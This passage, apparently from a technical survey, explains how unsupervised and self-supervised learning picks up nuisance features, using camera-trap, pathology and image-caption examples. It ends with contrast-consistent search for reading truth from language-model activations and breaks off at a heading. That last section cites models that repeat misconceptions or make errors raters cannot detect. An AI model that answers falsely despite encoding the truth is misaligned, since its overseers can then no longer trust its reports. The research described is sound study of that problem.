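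The same logic applies to automatic ways of choosing negatives. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026), which concerns audio representations, describes a 2024 method that draws an example's negatives from its own cluster. If the clusters separate day photographs from night ones, this should push an encoder towards features of the animals, but if they separate deer from foxes, it would push the encoder away from species. Predicting whether the method will help therefore requires knowing what the clusters represent.

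Robinson and colleagues designed implicit feature modification to avoid sacrificing one feature for another. It makes the matching artificially harder by moving partners apart and negatives closer, along whatever direction the encoder currently uses to tell them apart. The best such move has a simple form, so the method only changes the similarities in the loss:

L_ε = −log [ exp((z·z⁺ − ε)/τ) / ( exp((z·z⁺ − ε)/τ) + Σᵢ exp((z·zᵢ⁻ + ε)/τ) ) ].

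Training minimises the average of L and L_ε, so the encoder's current features still help reduce the loss, while additional features help with the harder version. In the batch of 16 photographs, setting ε to 0.1 raises the stamp encoder's loss in the harder version from 0.04 to about 0.26 bits. Recording the species can then reduce the loss by more, although spreading the stamps further apart could also reduce it.

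On the images with colour, shape and texture, implicit feature modification improved the encoding of all three features at every temperature tested. Gains elsewhere were smaller. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy rose from 80.4% to 81.1% at the best setting. On lung scans, the share of variance explained in one measure of breathing rose from 0.566 to 0.615, but some of the other medical gains were not statistically significant. The method seems a sensible addition that adds little computation, but it broadens what an encoder learns without using any information about what the user needs.

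### Augmentation as a statement of purpose

Choosing augmentations gives a user much more direct control. Each augmentation trains the encoder to ignore certain differences, so choosing one is a judgment about purpose, even if the engineer copies it from someone else's settings. Random colour shifts help with recognising objects because they stop the encoder from matching crops by colour, but they can make it less useful to someone who needs to tell red cars from yellow ones.

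In *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured this drawback by training MoCo, another contrastive method, with and without random rotations. They then trained linear probes to identify which of four orientations an image had and which of 100 kinds of object it showed.

| Training | Accuracy on rotation | Accuracy on objects |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo | 61.1% | 81.0% |
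| MoCo with rotation | 43.3% | 79.4% |
| Leave-one-out method with rotation | 65.2% | 80.2% |

Their own leave-one-out method, in the last row, places several small networks on top of one shared encoder. One network learns to ignore every augmentation, and each of the others stays sensitive to a particular one. The network that must stay sensitive to colour learns to match copies of a photograph that have the same colour shift, even if their rotations differ, and treats copies with other colour shifts as negatives. The shared encoder therefore has to keep information about both colour and rotation.

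On iNaturalist wildlife photographs of 1,010 species, the fullest version of the method reached 46.1% accuracy, compared with 36.2% for MoCo. *Leave-One-EquiVariant* (2024) adapts the idea to music and makes it more flexible by recording which augmentations each example received. However, both methods protect only properties that at least one listed augmentation changes. If no augmentation changes the camera's stamp, the stamp can still crowd out the features that identify the species.

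Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, ask what the two copies, or views, should have in common. They note that a representation which ignores the time of day is unsuitable for somebody who wants to classify the time of day, which is exactly the technician's complaint. For a target y, they say that the best views v₁ and v₂ of an image x minimise

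I(v₁;v₂), subject to I(v₁;y) = I(v₂;y) = I(x;y).

The views should share as little information as possible while each keeps everything about the target. In the invented collection, species amounts to 1 bit, so the biologist's ideal views would share only that bit, and the technician's would share only the bit for time of day. Like the information bottleneck, this rule requires a target.

Tian and colleagues showed this dependence with videos of a handwritten digit moving across a photograph. The encoder had to match earlier frames with a later image, and they controlled which properties the later image shared with those frames. When only the digit's identity was shared, a linear probe misclassified 16.8% of the digits. When the background was shared as well, it misclassified 88.2%, close to the 90% expected from guessing among ten digits. The average error in locating the digit likewise rose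 from 4 pixels when only position was shared to about 14 when the digit's identity was shared too.

In the first of these comparisons, the encoder still received as much information about the digit as before, but adding another shared feature was enough to remove the digit from its representation.

Tian and colleagues also tried to learn good views automatically. A network trained without labels removed too much of the shared information and gave unstable results, probably because nothing indicated which information to keep. With 5,000 labels, learned views raised accuracy on ten kinds of object to 86.0%, from 81.5% with ordinary red-green-blue images. When they started from a colour format that already separates brightness from hue, learned views raised accuracy only from 86.6% to 87.0%. A default format that suits the task can therefore improve accuracy as much as thousands of labels do.

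Randomly changing the brightness and colour of the camera-trap photographs would weaken the time of day as a cue, which should help the biologist and hinder the technician. It would not remove the cue completely, because an infrared night picture differs from a daytime picture in much more than brightness.

### Hiding features some of the time

An encoder that has to serve both people can't always ignore species or time of day. Tamkin, Glasgow and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Dropout*, argue that augmentation can help in such cases by occasionally destroying useful features. They point out that researchers already do this. Enough brightness shifts turn any photograph completely black, which hides the species. Researchers also convert images to grey at random, although they could convert every image if they wanted the encoder to ignore colour.

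For example, if an augmentation covers the stamp in half of all copies, both copies of a photograph show it only a quarter of the time. The encoder can still learn the stamp, but it needs other features to match the copies the rest of the time.

Tamkin and colleagues tested the idea with viewmaker networks, which learn to make the matching as hard as possible by altering images within a fixed limit on the size of the change. They placed digits, shapes or letters on CIFAR-10 images and checked how well linear probes could identify both the overlay and the object underneath.

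| Overlay | Object: standard augmentations | Object: viewmaker | Overlay: standard augmentations | Overlay: viewmaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 76.0% | 79.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Digits | 58.8% | 69.3% | 86.7% | 94.3% |
| Letters | 74.8% | 71.9% | 94.1% | 96.9% |

The learned alterations often scribbled over the added digits or letters, yet the encoders usually learned them better. With added letters, however, object recognition got slightly worse. In a similar test with spoken digits over background noise, the viewmaker did best on both tasks. Its accuracy on speech was still only 60.8%, compared with 92.4% without background noise, so the approach reduced the competition between features but did not remove it.

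They also analysed a simple linear model and showed that adding noise to the easiest feature can make the model learn other features faster. This is compatible with the rule of Tian and colleagues, which says that a user with a single known task should preserve the features relevant to that task and remove the rest. Hiding each feature some of the time is probably better when she has several tasks.

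### Predicting representations and slow features

Methods that predict in representation space avoid both negatives and pixels. *From Alignment to Prediction* (2026) describes the usual design, a joint-embedding predictive architecture. A context encoder represents the visible part of an input, a target encoder represents the hidden part, and a predictor tries to get from one representation to the other. *Social-JEPA* (2026) writes the loss as

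‖p(z_c) − sg(z_t)‖²,

where z_c is the representation of the context, z_t is the representation of the target and p is the predictor. The symbol sg, for "stop-gradient", means that training treats the target as fixed when it corrects the prediction. This matters because an encoder could otherwise reduce the error to zero by giving every image the same vector. Some systems use further measures against this collapse, such as requiring the representations to vary.

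This approach lets the encoder leave out unpredictable details, such as flickering leaves, which would only add prediction error. Its weakness is that an unchanging background is very easy to predict.

Sobal and colleagues showed this in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022). They made a million short videos of a moving dot and trained models to predict the next representation from the current one and the dot's movement. They used a linear probe to recover the dot's position from the representations. Some videos had background noise that changed in every frame, while others had noise that stayed fixed during a video but differed between videos.

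All the methods worked well when the noise changed. When the noise was fixed, the joint-embedding models failed, but a model trained to reconstruct pixels still worked unless the noise was very bright. Replacing the noise with a second, motionless dot caused a similar drop in performance.

The failure follows from the loss. If the encoder copies the fixed noise and the predictor passes it on unchanged, the prediction is perfect at every step. The noise differs between videos, so the representation varies as much as the method requires. The total loss is zero, but the representation contains nothing about the dot. Sobal and colleagues call the favoured patterns slow features because they change little over time.

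Whether this is a problem depends on how quickly the target feature changes. The species in view rarely changes within a camera trap's burst, so such a method can keep it, but it may record light and scenery instead, which change just as little and are probably easier to record. The problem is worse for a biologist who studies how foxes move, because movement changes from frame to frame. Sobal and colleagues used only a toy dataset, but they hypothesize that the problem extends to realistic video, where a model trained on dashboard footage might record the clouds instead of the traffic.

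### Images and captions

Contrastive learning also produces models that connect images with text. CLIP, the best known, uses one encoder for images and another for captions, and trains them to match each image with its own caption among the others in a batch. People write captions about what they think is worth mentioning, so captions add information about purpose. But the encoders only have to learn as much of this information as is needed to match images with captions.

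*Reducing Predictive Feature Suppression in Resource-Constrained Contrastive Image-Caption Retrieval* (Bleeker, Yates and de Rijke, 2022) gives a simple example. If one caption in a small batch mentions a kitten and another mentions a dog, those two words are enough to match the captions to their images, and the encoders can ignore everything else in both captions. But a later user may need to tell two kittens apart. The paper's method trains the caption's representation to keep enough information to reconstruct a summary vector produced by a general-purpose language encoder. Retrieval improved when the researchers set a minimum standard for this reconstruction, but not when they simply added it as a second loss.

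*Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2024) added easily identifiable information, much like the stamp, to both images and captions. It concludes that contrastive losses mostly capture features that are easy to tell apart, which may not be the best ones for the task. According to *SuperCLIP* (2025), CLIP's training makes poor use of detailed captions, and they can even lower its performance.

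Many X-rays in a batch may show the same condition, so several reports would fit each of those images equally well. An encoder that records only the medical findings therefore cannot reduce the loss below a certain level, which *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining* (2026) calls the semantic floor. The same effect appears in the table of 16 photographs, where an encoder that records only species cannot reduce the loss below 3 bits because eight photographs show the same animal.

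The encoders can only get below the floor by using details that identify one particular pair, such as the wording of a report or a marker at the edge of an image. Training initially improves both the loss and the accuracy on medical findings. Near the floor, further reductions in loss come from irrelevant cues, and the encoders begin to separate images that belong together. Accuracy can then fall while the loss continues to improve. This applies to zero-shot classification, in which the model compares an image with descriptions of each condition without using labelled examples.

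This agrees with the correlation that Robinson and colleagues found in much smaller models five years earlier. It also seems worse than ordinary suppression, where an easy feature stops the encoder from learning a useful one, because further training can damage a useful feature that the encoder has already learned. The mechanism depends on having many images with the same meaning, so it is probably strongest in specialised collections, with camera-trap photographs of two species as an extreme example. Models trained on broad collections can still pick up irrelevant cues. Kauffmann and colleagues found cues such as people and printed text in released general-purpose image models.

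An engineer who monitors only the contrastive loss would see steady progress throughout. She would need at least a few labelled examples of the target to know when to stop.

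## How the collection of unlabelled data shapes what is learned

How strong a pattern is depends on the make-up of the collection as well as on the objective. In the example with brightness and shape scores, day/night dominated partly because half of the photographs came from the night. If the share of night photographs is p, the variance between day and night is

36 p(1 − p),

where 36 is the square of the gap between the average brightness by day and by night. With p at one half this is 9, far more than the variance of about 1 between deer and foxes. If p is below about 0.03, it is less than 1, and both PCA and two-means find the species difference first. The biologist could therefore get the grouping she wants by switching off most of her cameras at dusk, although she would then miss many of the animals that are active at night.

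### Copies, cameras and framing

Few collectors deliberately choose how often each subject appears in their data. A camera that fires in bursts may photograph one resting deer a thousand times, and k-means gives those pictures as much weight as pictures of a thousand different deer. In contrastive learning, two near-duplicates may be treated as negatives in the same batch. The animal, light and scenery are the same in both, so the encoder can separate them only by irrelevant details such as the time printed on the image.

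The source of a photograph can also be a strong pattern. If 50 fixed cameras, each with its own view, contribute equally to the collection, recognising the camera provides log₂ 50, or about 5.6, bits of information for matching two copies of a photograph, while recognising the species provides 1 bit.

The framing of photographs also affects what is learned, because it determines what two crops of a picture have in common. Purushwalkam and Gupta (2020), in *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, point out that ImageNet photographs usually centre on one object, so two crops tend to show parts of the same thing. In a photograph of a room, one crop may show a chair and the other a table. Contrastive training then pushes the encoder to represent chairs and tables alike, although object recognition requires telling them apart.

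Purushwalkam and Gupta also measured which changes the trained networks had learned to ignore. MoCo scored 84.2% for ignoring partial concealment of an object, compared with 80.9% for a supervised network. This makes sense, since a crop hides part of the object. But MoCo did worse on changes of viewpoint (85.2% against 89.5%) and on differences between objects of the same kind (62.5% against 66.1%). They conclude that much of the success of these methods came from how ImageNet's images are framed. The networks are old, but the argument about crops applies to any method that matches crops.

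If a small fox is equally likely to be anywhere in a camera-trap photograph, a crop covering a fifth of the frame has, on average, a one-in-five chance of including any given part of the fox. Two crops of the same photograph are more likely to share the light and vegetation than to both include the fox.

### Hospital signatures in pathology

Pathologists diagnose many cancers from thin slices of tissue, which a laboratory stains and scans. Several groups have trained self-supervised networks, known as pathology foundation models, on huge numbers of small patches from these very large scans. A developer can then build a diagnostic tool on the representation that such a network learns, using relatively few labels. However, laboratories preserve, cut, stain and scan tissue differently, so the images carry batch effects much like those in genomics.

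In *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on the features of nine histopathology foundation models to identify which site or hospital a slide patch came from. For most models, the probes were more than 90% accurate on lung cancer slides from five sites, where guessing would give about 20%. They were almost perfect on lymph node slides from two Dutch hospitals.

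The evidence for a hospital signature is strong. Kömen and colleagues kept each patient's patches entirely in either the training or the test data, so the probes could not succeed by recognising individual patients. Each collection also covered one organ and one disease, and the lung patients had similar clinical characteristics across sites.

Being able to tell which hospital a patch came from does not necessarily make diagnosis worse, so probes were also trained to distinguish tumour from normal tissue. Every training set had 30,000 patches, half from each hospital and half showing tumour, but the share of tumour patches that came from each hospital varied.

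| Training set | Tumour share at hospital A | Tumour share at hospital B | Patches that contradict "A means tumour" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 50% | 50% | 15,000 |
| Mild overlap | 67% | 33% | 10,000 |
| Strong overlap | 83% | 17% | 5,000 |
| Complete overlap | 100% | 0% | 0 |

In the test set, all the tumour patches came from hospital B and all the normal ones from hospital A, so a probe that relied only on the hospital would get every test patch wrong. Accuracy was above 90% after balanced training. It dropped significantly after training with strong overlap, and with complete overlap it fell below the 50% expected from guessing.

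Under complete overlap, the labels fit "tumour" and "hospital" equally well, so the low accuracy shows that the hospital was easier for the probes to use. The result for strong overlap is more worrying in practice, because the probes still partly followed the hospital rule even though 5,000 labelled patches contradicted it. The models had kept the information about tumours, since the balanced training set produced such accurate probes, but the irrelevant information about the hospital was more prominent.

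Distances between representations showed the same pattern. Kömen and colleagues found that a tumour patch was about as far from tumour patches from the other hospital as from normal patches from its own. Clustering would therefore tend to group slides by hospital, and a search for similar cases would tend to return slides from the same hospital.

### Comparing the hospital with the disease

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, turned this comparison into a single number. They took 2,000 patches covering five cancer types and five medical centres, found the 50 nearest neighbours of each patch, and calculated

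robustness index = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre),

with both counts added up over all patches. If an average patch shares its cancer type with 30 neighbours and its centre with 40, the index is 0.75. Of the ten publicly available foundation models they evaluated, only Virchow2 scored above 1. They also trained a classifier on the full representations to predict each property.

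| Model | Robustness index | Accuracy on cancer type | Accuracy on medical centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.74 | 83.0% | 99.3% |
| Phikon | 0.84 | 82.9% | 98.7% |
| UNI | 0.88 | 71.3% | 95.6% |
| UNI2-h | 0.93 | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| Virchow2 | 1.2 | 78.6% | 95.7% |

(The accuracies for Virchow2 are for the shorter of its two representations.)

The gap between the last two columns partly reflects the difficulty of the tasks. As de Jong and colleagues acknowledge, some patches may not contain enough information to identify the tissue. The index is also limited because patches from one slide always share both cancer type and centre. Counting them as neighbours adds equally to the numerator and denominator, which pulls the index towards 1.

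Their analysis of errors is better evidence of harm. If the centre had no influence, about 20% of the neighbours that lead a nearest-neighbour classifier to name the wrong cancer would come from the same centre as the patch, since this part of the analysis used two cancers with slides from all five centres. For Phikon-v2, the closest of these neighbours came from the same centre more than 95% of the time. A logistic regression can give less weight to misleading features, but it also tended to make mistakes on the patches that the nearest-neighbour method misclassified because of their centre.

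Phikon-v2 had the highest accuracy in the table at predicting both cancer type and medical centre. De Jong and colleagues therefore question whether some of the apparent skill at recognising cancer depends on recognising the centre, in which case it might not carry over to a new hospital. A developer who chose a model by its accuracy on familiar hospitals could easily pick the one most sensitive to differences between those hospitals.

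### What reduced the hospital signature

The most common remedy is stain normalisation, which adjusts the colours of every patch to match a shared reference. Kömen and colleagues found that it made linear probes less accurate at predicting the source, but for most models their accuracy still exceeded 80% on the five lung sites and 97% on the two hospitals. Normalisation also improved tumour detection after training with overlap, but detection was still no better than guessing when the overlap was complete. It seems to remove the most obvious differences between sources and leave subtler ones.

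Later work used a broader benchmark, PathoROB, which covers 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026). *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises a study in which Kömen and others scored 20 models between 0.463 and 0.877 and found none fully robust. These scores are not comparable with the ratio above because they use a different scale. Even combining stain normalisation with batch correction of the representations did not eliminate the loss of accuracy across centres.

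Further training has produced larger gains. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that its method raised the PathoROB score of every model tested by 0.048 to 0.366, and the scores tended to converge at about 0.9. The models' ability to group patches by biological class changed comparatively little, although it fell slightly for every model on one of the collections. The analysis of contrastive views would predict such gains if the matched images show the same tissue with different stains or scanners.

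Hospitals can also differ in ways that matter medically, because they treat different patients. De Jong and colleagues doubt that anyone can remove the hospital's signature afterwards without bias, since information about the hospital probably overlaps with information about disease. Subtracting averages from the camera-trap photographs had the same drawback when species and time of day overlapped.

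### More data of the same kind

A larger sample reduces sampling error, the chance difference between a sample and its source, but not the difference between what the method is designed to find and what the user wants.

Suppose an analyst scales brightness so that its variance is 1.35, slightly more than the 1.25 for shape. With 100 photographs, chance variation would give shape the larger variance in about 19% of samples, and the first principal component would then reflect species more than brightness. This would happen in about 0.3% of samples with 1,000 photographs, and almost never with 10,000. As the collection grows, repeated analyses of new samples would therefore agree more consistently on brightness, even though the biologist is interested in species.

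More varied data can help a great deal when it breaks a link between the target and a nuisance feature. In the tumour experiment, the balanced and completely overlapping training sets had the same number of patches, but the balanced set produced accurate probes and the overlapping set produced probes worse than guessing. Adding a million patches to the overlapping set in the same arrangement would not have helped the probe separate tumour status from hospital, but adding some tumour patches from hospital B would have.

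It is less clear that variety helps while a model is learning without labels. Recognising the hospital helps a contrastive encoder more when the data come from more hospitals, just as identifying one of 50 cameras provides more bits than identifying one of two. This could be one reason why Kömen and colleagues found that newer models, trained on more slides, generally carried stronger hospital signatures. But the newer models Virchow and UNI also performed somewhat better when hospital and tumour were correlated, which suggests that they had learned more about the tissue too.

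*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports a correlation of 0.692 between the amount of training data and robustness in the later study of 20 models. Larger collections often come from more places, so this correlation cannot separate the effect of amount from that of variety, and it need not contradict the argument about sampling error. For example, *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology diagnosis and analysis* lists 1.5 million slides from one cancer centre for Virchow, and 3.1 million from that centre and diverse institutions worldwide for Virchow2, at the same model size. Virchow2 has the higher robustness index (1.2 against 0.93), but the difference could come from the number of slides, their variety or the changes its developers made to the training.

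Enlarging the model seems less promising. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, compared twelve pathology models under eleven realistic kinds of image change and found that mid-sized models were at least as resilient as larger ones. They recommend focusing on data quality, additional types of data and a closer match to the intended domain. Model rankings also appear fairly stable. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) tested 20 models on three benchmarks and found correlations of about 0.90 between the rankings. Published comparisons can therefore be useful to a hospital even if its own slides differ from those tested.

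### Unlabelled data alongside labels

Semi-supervised learning combines a small labelled set with a large unlabelled one. It can work very well, but the unlabelled examples can also influence the result more than the labels do, leading the method to learn the wrong pattern.

One common approach fits a model of how the photographs and labels arise by maximising

log L = Σᵢ log p(xᵢ, yᵢ) + Σⱼ log p(xⱼ),

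where i runs over the labelled photographs and j over the unlabelled ones. With 10 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled photographs, the second sum has a thousand times as many terms.

Suppose the biologist's model assumes that each species forms one bell-shaped cloud in brightness and shape. This is wrong, because each species really forms two clouds, one by day and one by night. She labels six deer and four foxes, half of each photographed at night. The model can use its two clouds in either of two ways:

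- One cloud covers the deer and the other the foxes, and both are very wide in brightness. This agrees with all ten labels.
- One cloud covers the day and the other the night. These clouds are tighter, which raises the log-likelihood of each unlabelled photograph by about 1.36 bits. Five of the ten labelled photographs now fall in the wrong cloud, at a cost of about 104 bits each.

The day/night fit gains about 13,600 bits on the unlabelled photographs and loses about 500 on the labelled ones, so its likelihood is much higher. It would have the higher likelihood with any more than about 370 unlabelled photographs. Its classifier would label every day photograph a deer and every night photograph a fox, or the reverse, and be right half the time. The same model fitted to the ten labelled photographs alone would typically identify more than 90% of the animals.

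A program that starts from the labelled photographs and improves the fit in small steps could still stop at the fit that groups the photographs by species. But it would have missed the best fit by luck, and a more thorough search would make the classifier worse.

Cozman et al. (2003), in *Semi-Supervised Learning of Mixture Models*, showed mathematically that unlabelled data can cause this kind of harm, increasing classification error even where more labelled data would reduce it. They traced the effect to bias, meaning error that remains however large the sample is. If the biologist instead allows two clouds per species, the unlabelled photographs help to locate all four clouds, and the biologist can use the labels to identify the species in each.

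### When unlabelled data help

Unlabelled examples can reveal only how the inputs are distributed, so they help only if this distribution is connected to the target. Such a connection is more likely when the target is a cause of the inputs. The species in front of the camera partly determines how a photograph looks, so the distribution of photographs is a blend of deer pictures and fox pictures. The light also affects the photograph, so the blend reflects the time of day as well as the species. If the biologist instead wants to predict from the weather whether a fox will pass that night, ten more years of weather records would show how common cold nights are, but not how foxes respond to them.

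Singh, Nowak and Zhu worked out in *Unlabeled data* when unlabelled data are useful under the cluster assumption, which says that the target changes smoothly within certain regions of the data but may jump between them. If the gap between two regions is wide compared with the spacing between labelled examples, the labelled examples already reveal it, and unlabelled ones add nothing. If the gap is narrow even compared with the spacing between unlabelled examples, neither kind reveals it. Unlabelled data help when the gap's width falls between these extremes, and they can also help when regions overlap enough for changes in density to show the boundaries.

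For n labelled and m unlabelled examples with d features, these spacings are roughly n^(−1/d) and m^(−1/d). The paper's comparison of error rates assumes that m is much larger than n^(2d), which grows quickly with the number of features. With ten labelled examples and two features, this means many more than 10,000 unlabelled examples, which a camera-trap project could collect. With ten features, it means many more than 10²⁰. This is a condition for a mathematical guarantee, and practical methods may succeed with far fewer examples.

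If the labels cover all four combinations of species and time, the cluster assumption suits the invented photographs better than the two-cloud model does, because each combination can form its own region.

Ben-David et al. (2008) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?* They proved that, for some simple one-dimensional problems with a smooth distribution, knowing the entire distribution of inputs reduces the number of labels needed by at most a constant factor, such as two. They also showed that common semi-supervised methods can mislead even when each class forms a single peak. The gains found by Singh and colleagues are compatible with these results because they depend on breaks in the distribution, which the smooth cases lack.

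Unlabelled collections often also contain things outside the user's categories, such as badgers and empty frames. In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) rebuilt several widely used methods in one framework and found that such examples can substantially reduce performance. They also found that researchers often underreported how well simple methods do with labelled data alone, which made unlabelled data look more useful than it was.

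*A Realistic Evaluation of Semi-Supervised Learning for Fine-Grained Classification* (2021) repeated the test on images of birds and fungi, with many similar species and very uneven numbers of pictures per species. Unlabelled images from other classes helped when a network was trained from scratch, presumably because it still learned general visual features from them. When training started from a network that was already good at related images, they did not help and often made results worse. Self-training, which uses a model's predictions on unlabelled images as extra training labels, was the least affected.

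So the biologist should probably use her badger photographs to learn general features if she has no suitable pretrained model, and leave them out if she has one. Either way, she needs a baseline that uses only the labelled photographs to tell whether the unlabelled ones help.

### Curation and reference images

Developers of large image models usually curate their data, selecting or balancing images before training. In *Divide and Contrast*, Tian, Hénaff and van den Oord (2021) found that contrastive learning produced much worse representations from large, less curated collections than from curated ones like ImageNet. They suggested that the wide range of rare subjects makes most negatives too easy to tell apart from the image they are compared with, and they improved the results by using clusters to find more similar negatives. *DINOv3* (2025) also warns that adding more data does not necessarily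 improve a model.

One way to curate is to start from images that somebody already considers useful. *DINOv2* (2023) describes the steps for its training collection:

1. Remove near-duplicates from a large pool of web images.
2. Run the web images and several curated reference collections through an existing self-supervised network.
3. For each reference image, keep the web images with the most similar representations, typically four when the reference collection is large.

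*Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026) describes a collection of 142 million images selected from a pool of 1.2 billion by their similarity to reference datasets, including ImageNet-22k and Google Landmarks. A web photograph that resembles an ImageNet object or a famous building is therefore more likely to be selected than one that resembles neither. Nobody labels the web images, but the choice of references reflects a judgment about what the model is for. *Automated data curation for self-supervised learning in underwater acoustic analysis* (2025) makes the related objection that the method, though considered self-supervised, still needs a large labelled dataset to match against.

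The biologist could use the same method with clear photographs of deer and foxes as references. But the existing network determines which images count as similar, so if it responds mainly to light, daytime references will retrieve more daytime photographs, whatever animals they show.

Vo and others proposed a way to curate images without a reference collection. Their method, hierarchical k-means, clusters the images, then clusters the centres of those clusters, and repeats this several times before drawing a balanced sample from the resulting tree. It is meant to correct for the uneven mix of web images, in which a few subjects are very common and most are rare. Ordinary k-means tends to put many of its centres in crowded regions, so taking an equal number of images from each cluster still gives mostly common subjects.

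*EndoDINO* (2025) applied this to video from examinations of the digestive tract. Its developers began with 3.5 billion frames, kept five frames per second instead of 30, and removed duplicates and near-duplicates, leaving 112 million. They then built a four-level tree, with 5 million clusters at the bottom and 5,000 at the top, and drew balanced training sets of 100,000 to 10 million frames. They inspected the clusters and found that removing near-duplicates first was important for cluster quality.

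Balancing can also strengthen a nuisance feature. If only 2% of the camera-trap photographs were taken at night, the variance between day and night is about 0.7, and species is the stronger pattern. If a curator finds the rare night cluster and samples it as often as the day photographs, that variance rises to 9, and time of day becomes the stronger pattern again. If foxes were rare instead, and the clusters separated them from deer, balancing would help the biologist. She therefore needs to know what the clusters represent before she balances them.

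*DINOv3* combines both approaches on public Instagram images, selecting one part of the data by hierarchical clustering and another by retrieval, to balance general usefulness against performance. The right proportions again depend on the model's purpose, and the training loss may not show what they are. *EndoDINO* tested saved versions of its models on medical tasks throughout training and reported that the loss did not perfectly match performance on those tasks.

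## Looking for truth inside language models without labels

The developers of a medical image model can check it on labelled images when the training loss is a poor guide. But language models, the text-predicting networks behind chatbots, may increasingly handle questions that nobody can label, such as whether a very long program contains a hidden flaw. Here, the target is whether a statement is true.

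A language model may give a false answer even if it has the information to answer correctly. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) point out that a model trained to imitate people may repeat common misconceptions, while one trained to get high ratings from people may make errors the raters cannot detect. They proposed reading the answer from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. A linear probe trained on labels could do this, but if the labels came from people, it might learn what people believe instead of what is true. They therefore looked for a way to train the probe without labels.

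Researchers disagree about whether language models know or believe anything. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) uses "knowledge" as shorthand for information about the real world encoded in a model, and that narrow sense is enough for this section.

### Contrast-consistent search

The method of Burns and colleagues, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. It works as follows:

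1. Turn each yes/no question into a contrast pair, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Nobody has to know which of the two is correct.
2. Run both texts through the language model and record the activations φ(x⁺) for the "Yes" text and φ(x⁻) for the "No" text.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation. This normalisation removes the obvious difference between the two words, much as subtracting the day and night averages removed the difference in light from the photographs.
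4. Train a linear probe that turns each normalised activation into a number p between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the text is true.

For each pair, the probe's loss is

L = [ p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)) ]² + min{ p(x⁺), p(x⁻) }²,

and training minimises the average over all pairs. The first term, for consistency, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always answering 0.5, so the second term, for confidence, rewards it for giving one of the two texts a probability near zero.

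| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To answer a question, the method averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). In the second row this gives 0.85, so the answer is "yes".

The loss does not distinguish truth from falsehood, because a perfect probe with all its answers reversed also has a loss of zero. Burns and colleagues therefore scored each probe both ways on the test questions and reported the higher accuracy, although they also describe how, in principle, to choose between the two without labels. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), which studies a related method in small language models, calls its direction label-free only up to one sign bit and notes that measuring accuracy needs labels too. That method also starts from pairs of true and false completions,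 so somebody has to know the facts to write them.

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five of the models, excluding one that had already trained on most of the datasets. The models' own answers averaged 67.2% after an adjustment that balanced the two options, and a probe trained with labels averaged 83.7%. The accuracy of CCS also varied less with the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points against 6.1 for the adjusted answers.

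They also tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with questions answered incorrectly. Most models were robust to this, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This result comes closest to the original aim, since the probe stayed accurate when the model's output became less accurate, but it comes from a single model.

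Burns and colleagues said the method works because truth has consistency properties that few other features in a language model are likely to have. If they are right, searching for consistency should usually lead to truth.

### Any yes/no feature can reach the lowest loss

Farquhar and colleagues proved that the loss itself gives no reason to expect this. Let h be any feature that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Consider a probe that outputs

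p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h.

The consistency term is [ h − (1 − (1 − h)) ]² = [ h − h ]² = 0. The confidence term is min{ h, 1 − h }², which is also 0 because either h or 1 − h is 0. The total loss is therefore 0, the lowest possible. The averaged answer is ½[ h + (1 − (1 − h)) ] = h, so the probe classifies the questions by whether they have an even number of letters. The same proof works if h instead represents truth, the topic of the question or the result of a coin toss.

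Their other theorem covers probes with outputs between 0 and 1. Any such probe can be made to classify by the feature h, with the same loss, by replacing p with 1 − p for both texts wherever the probe's answer differs from h. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, and the consistency term is still 0.01. The original confidence term would change from 0.04 to 0.01, because it rewards only outputs near 0, not outputs near 1. Farquhar and colleagues corrected this in their proof and experiments, and the corrected term is 0.01 before and after the replacement.

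The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training finds them or that a linear probe can express them. Linearity may not restrict the probe much on the training data. With one prompt wording, 600 questions give 1,200 texts, and if each activation has several thousand numbers, a linear probe can generally fit any assignment of answers, even a random one. Unlike a random assignment, many real patterns would also hold on new questions. Which pattern the probe learns depends on its inductive biases, and Farquhar and colleagues note that the prompt, the training algorithm and the choice of model can all affect these biases. They compare their result to the one on disentangled representations discussed earlier. Their theorems do not rule out CCS finding the truth every time, but that success would need another explanation.

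### Banana, Shed and Alice

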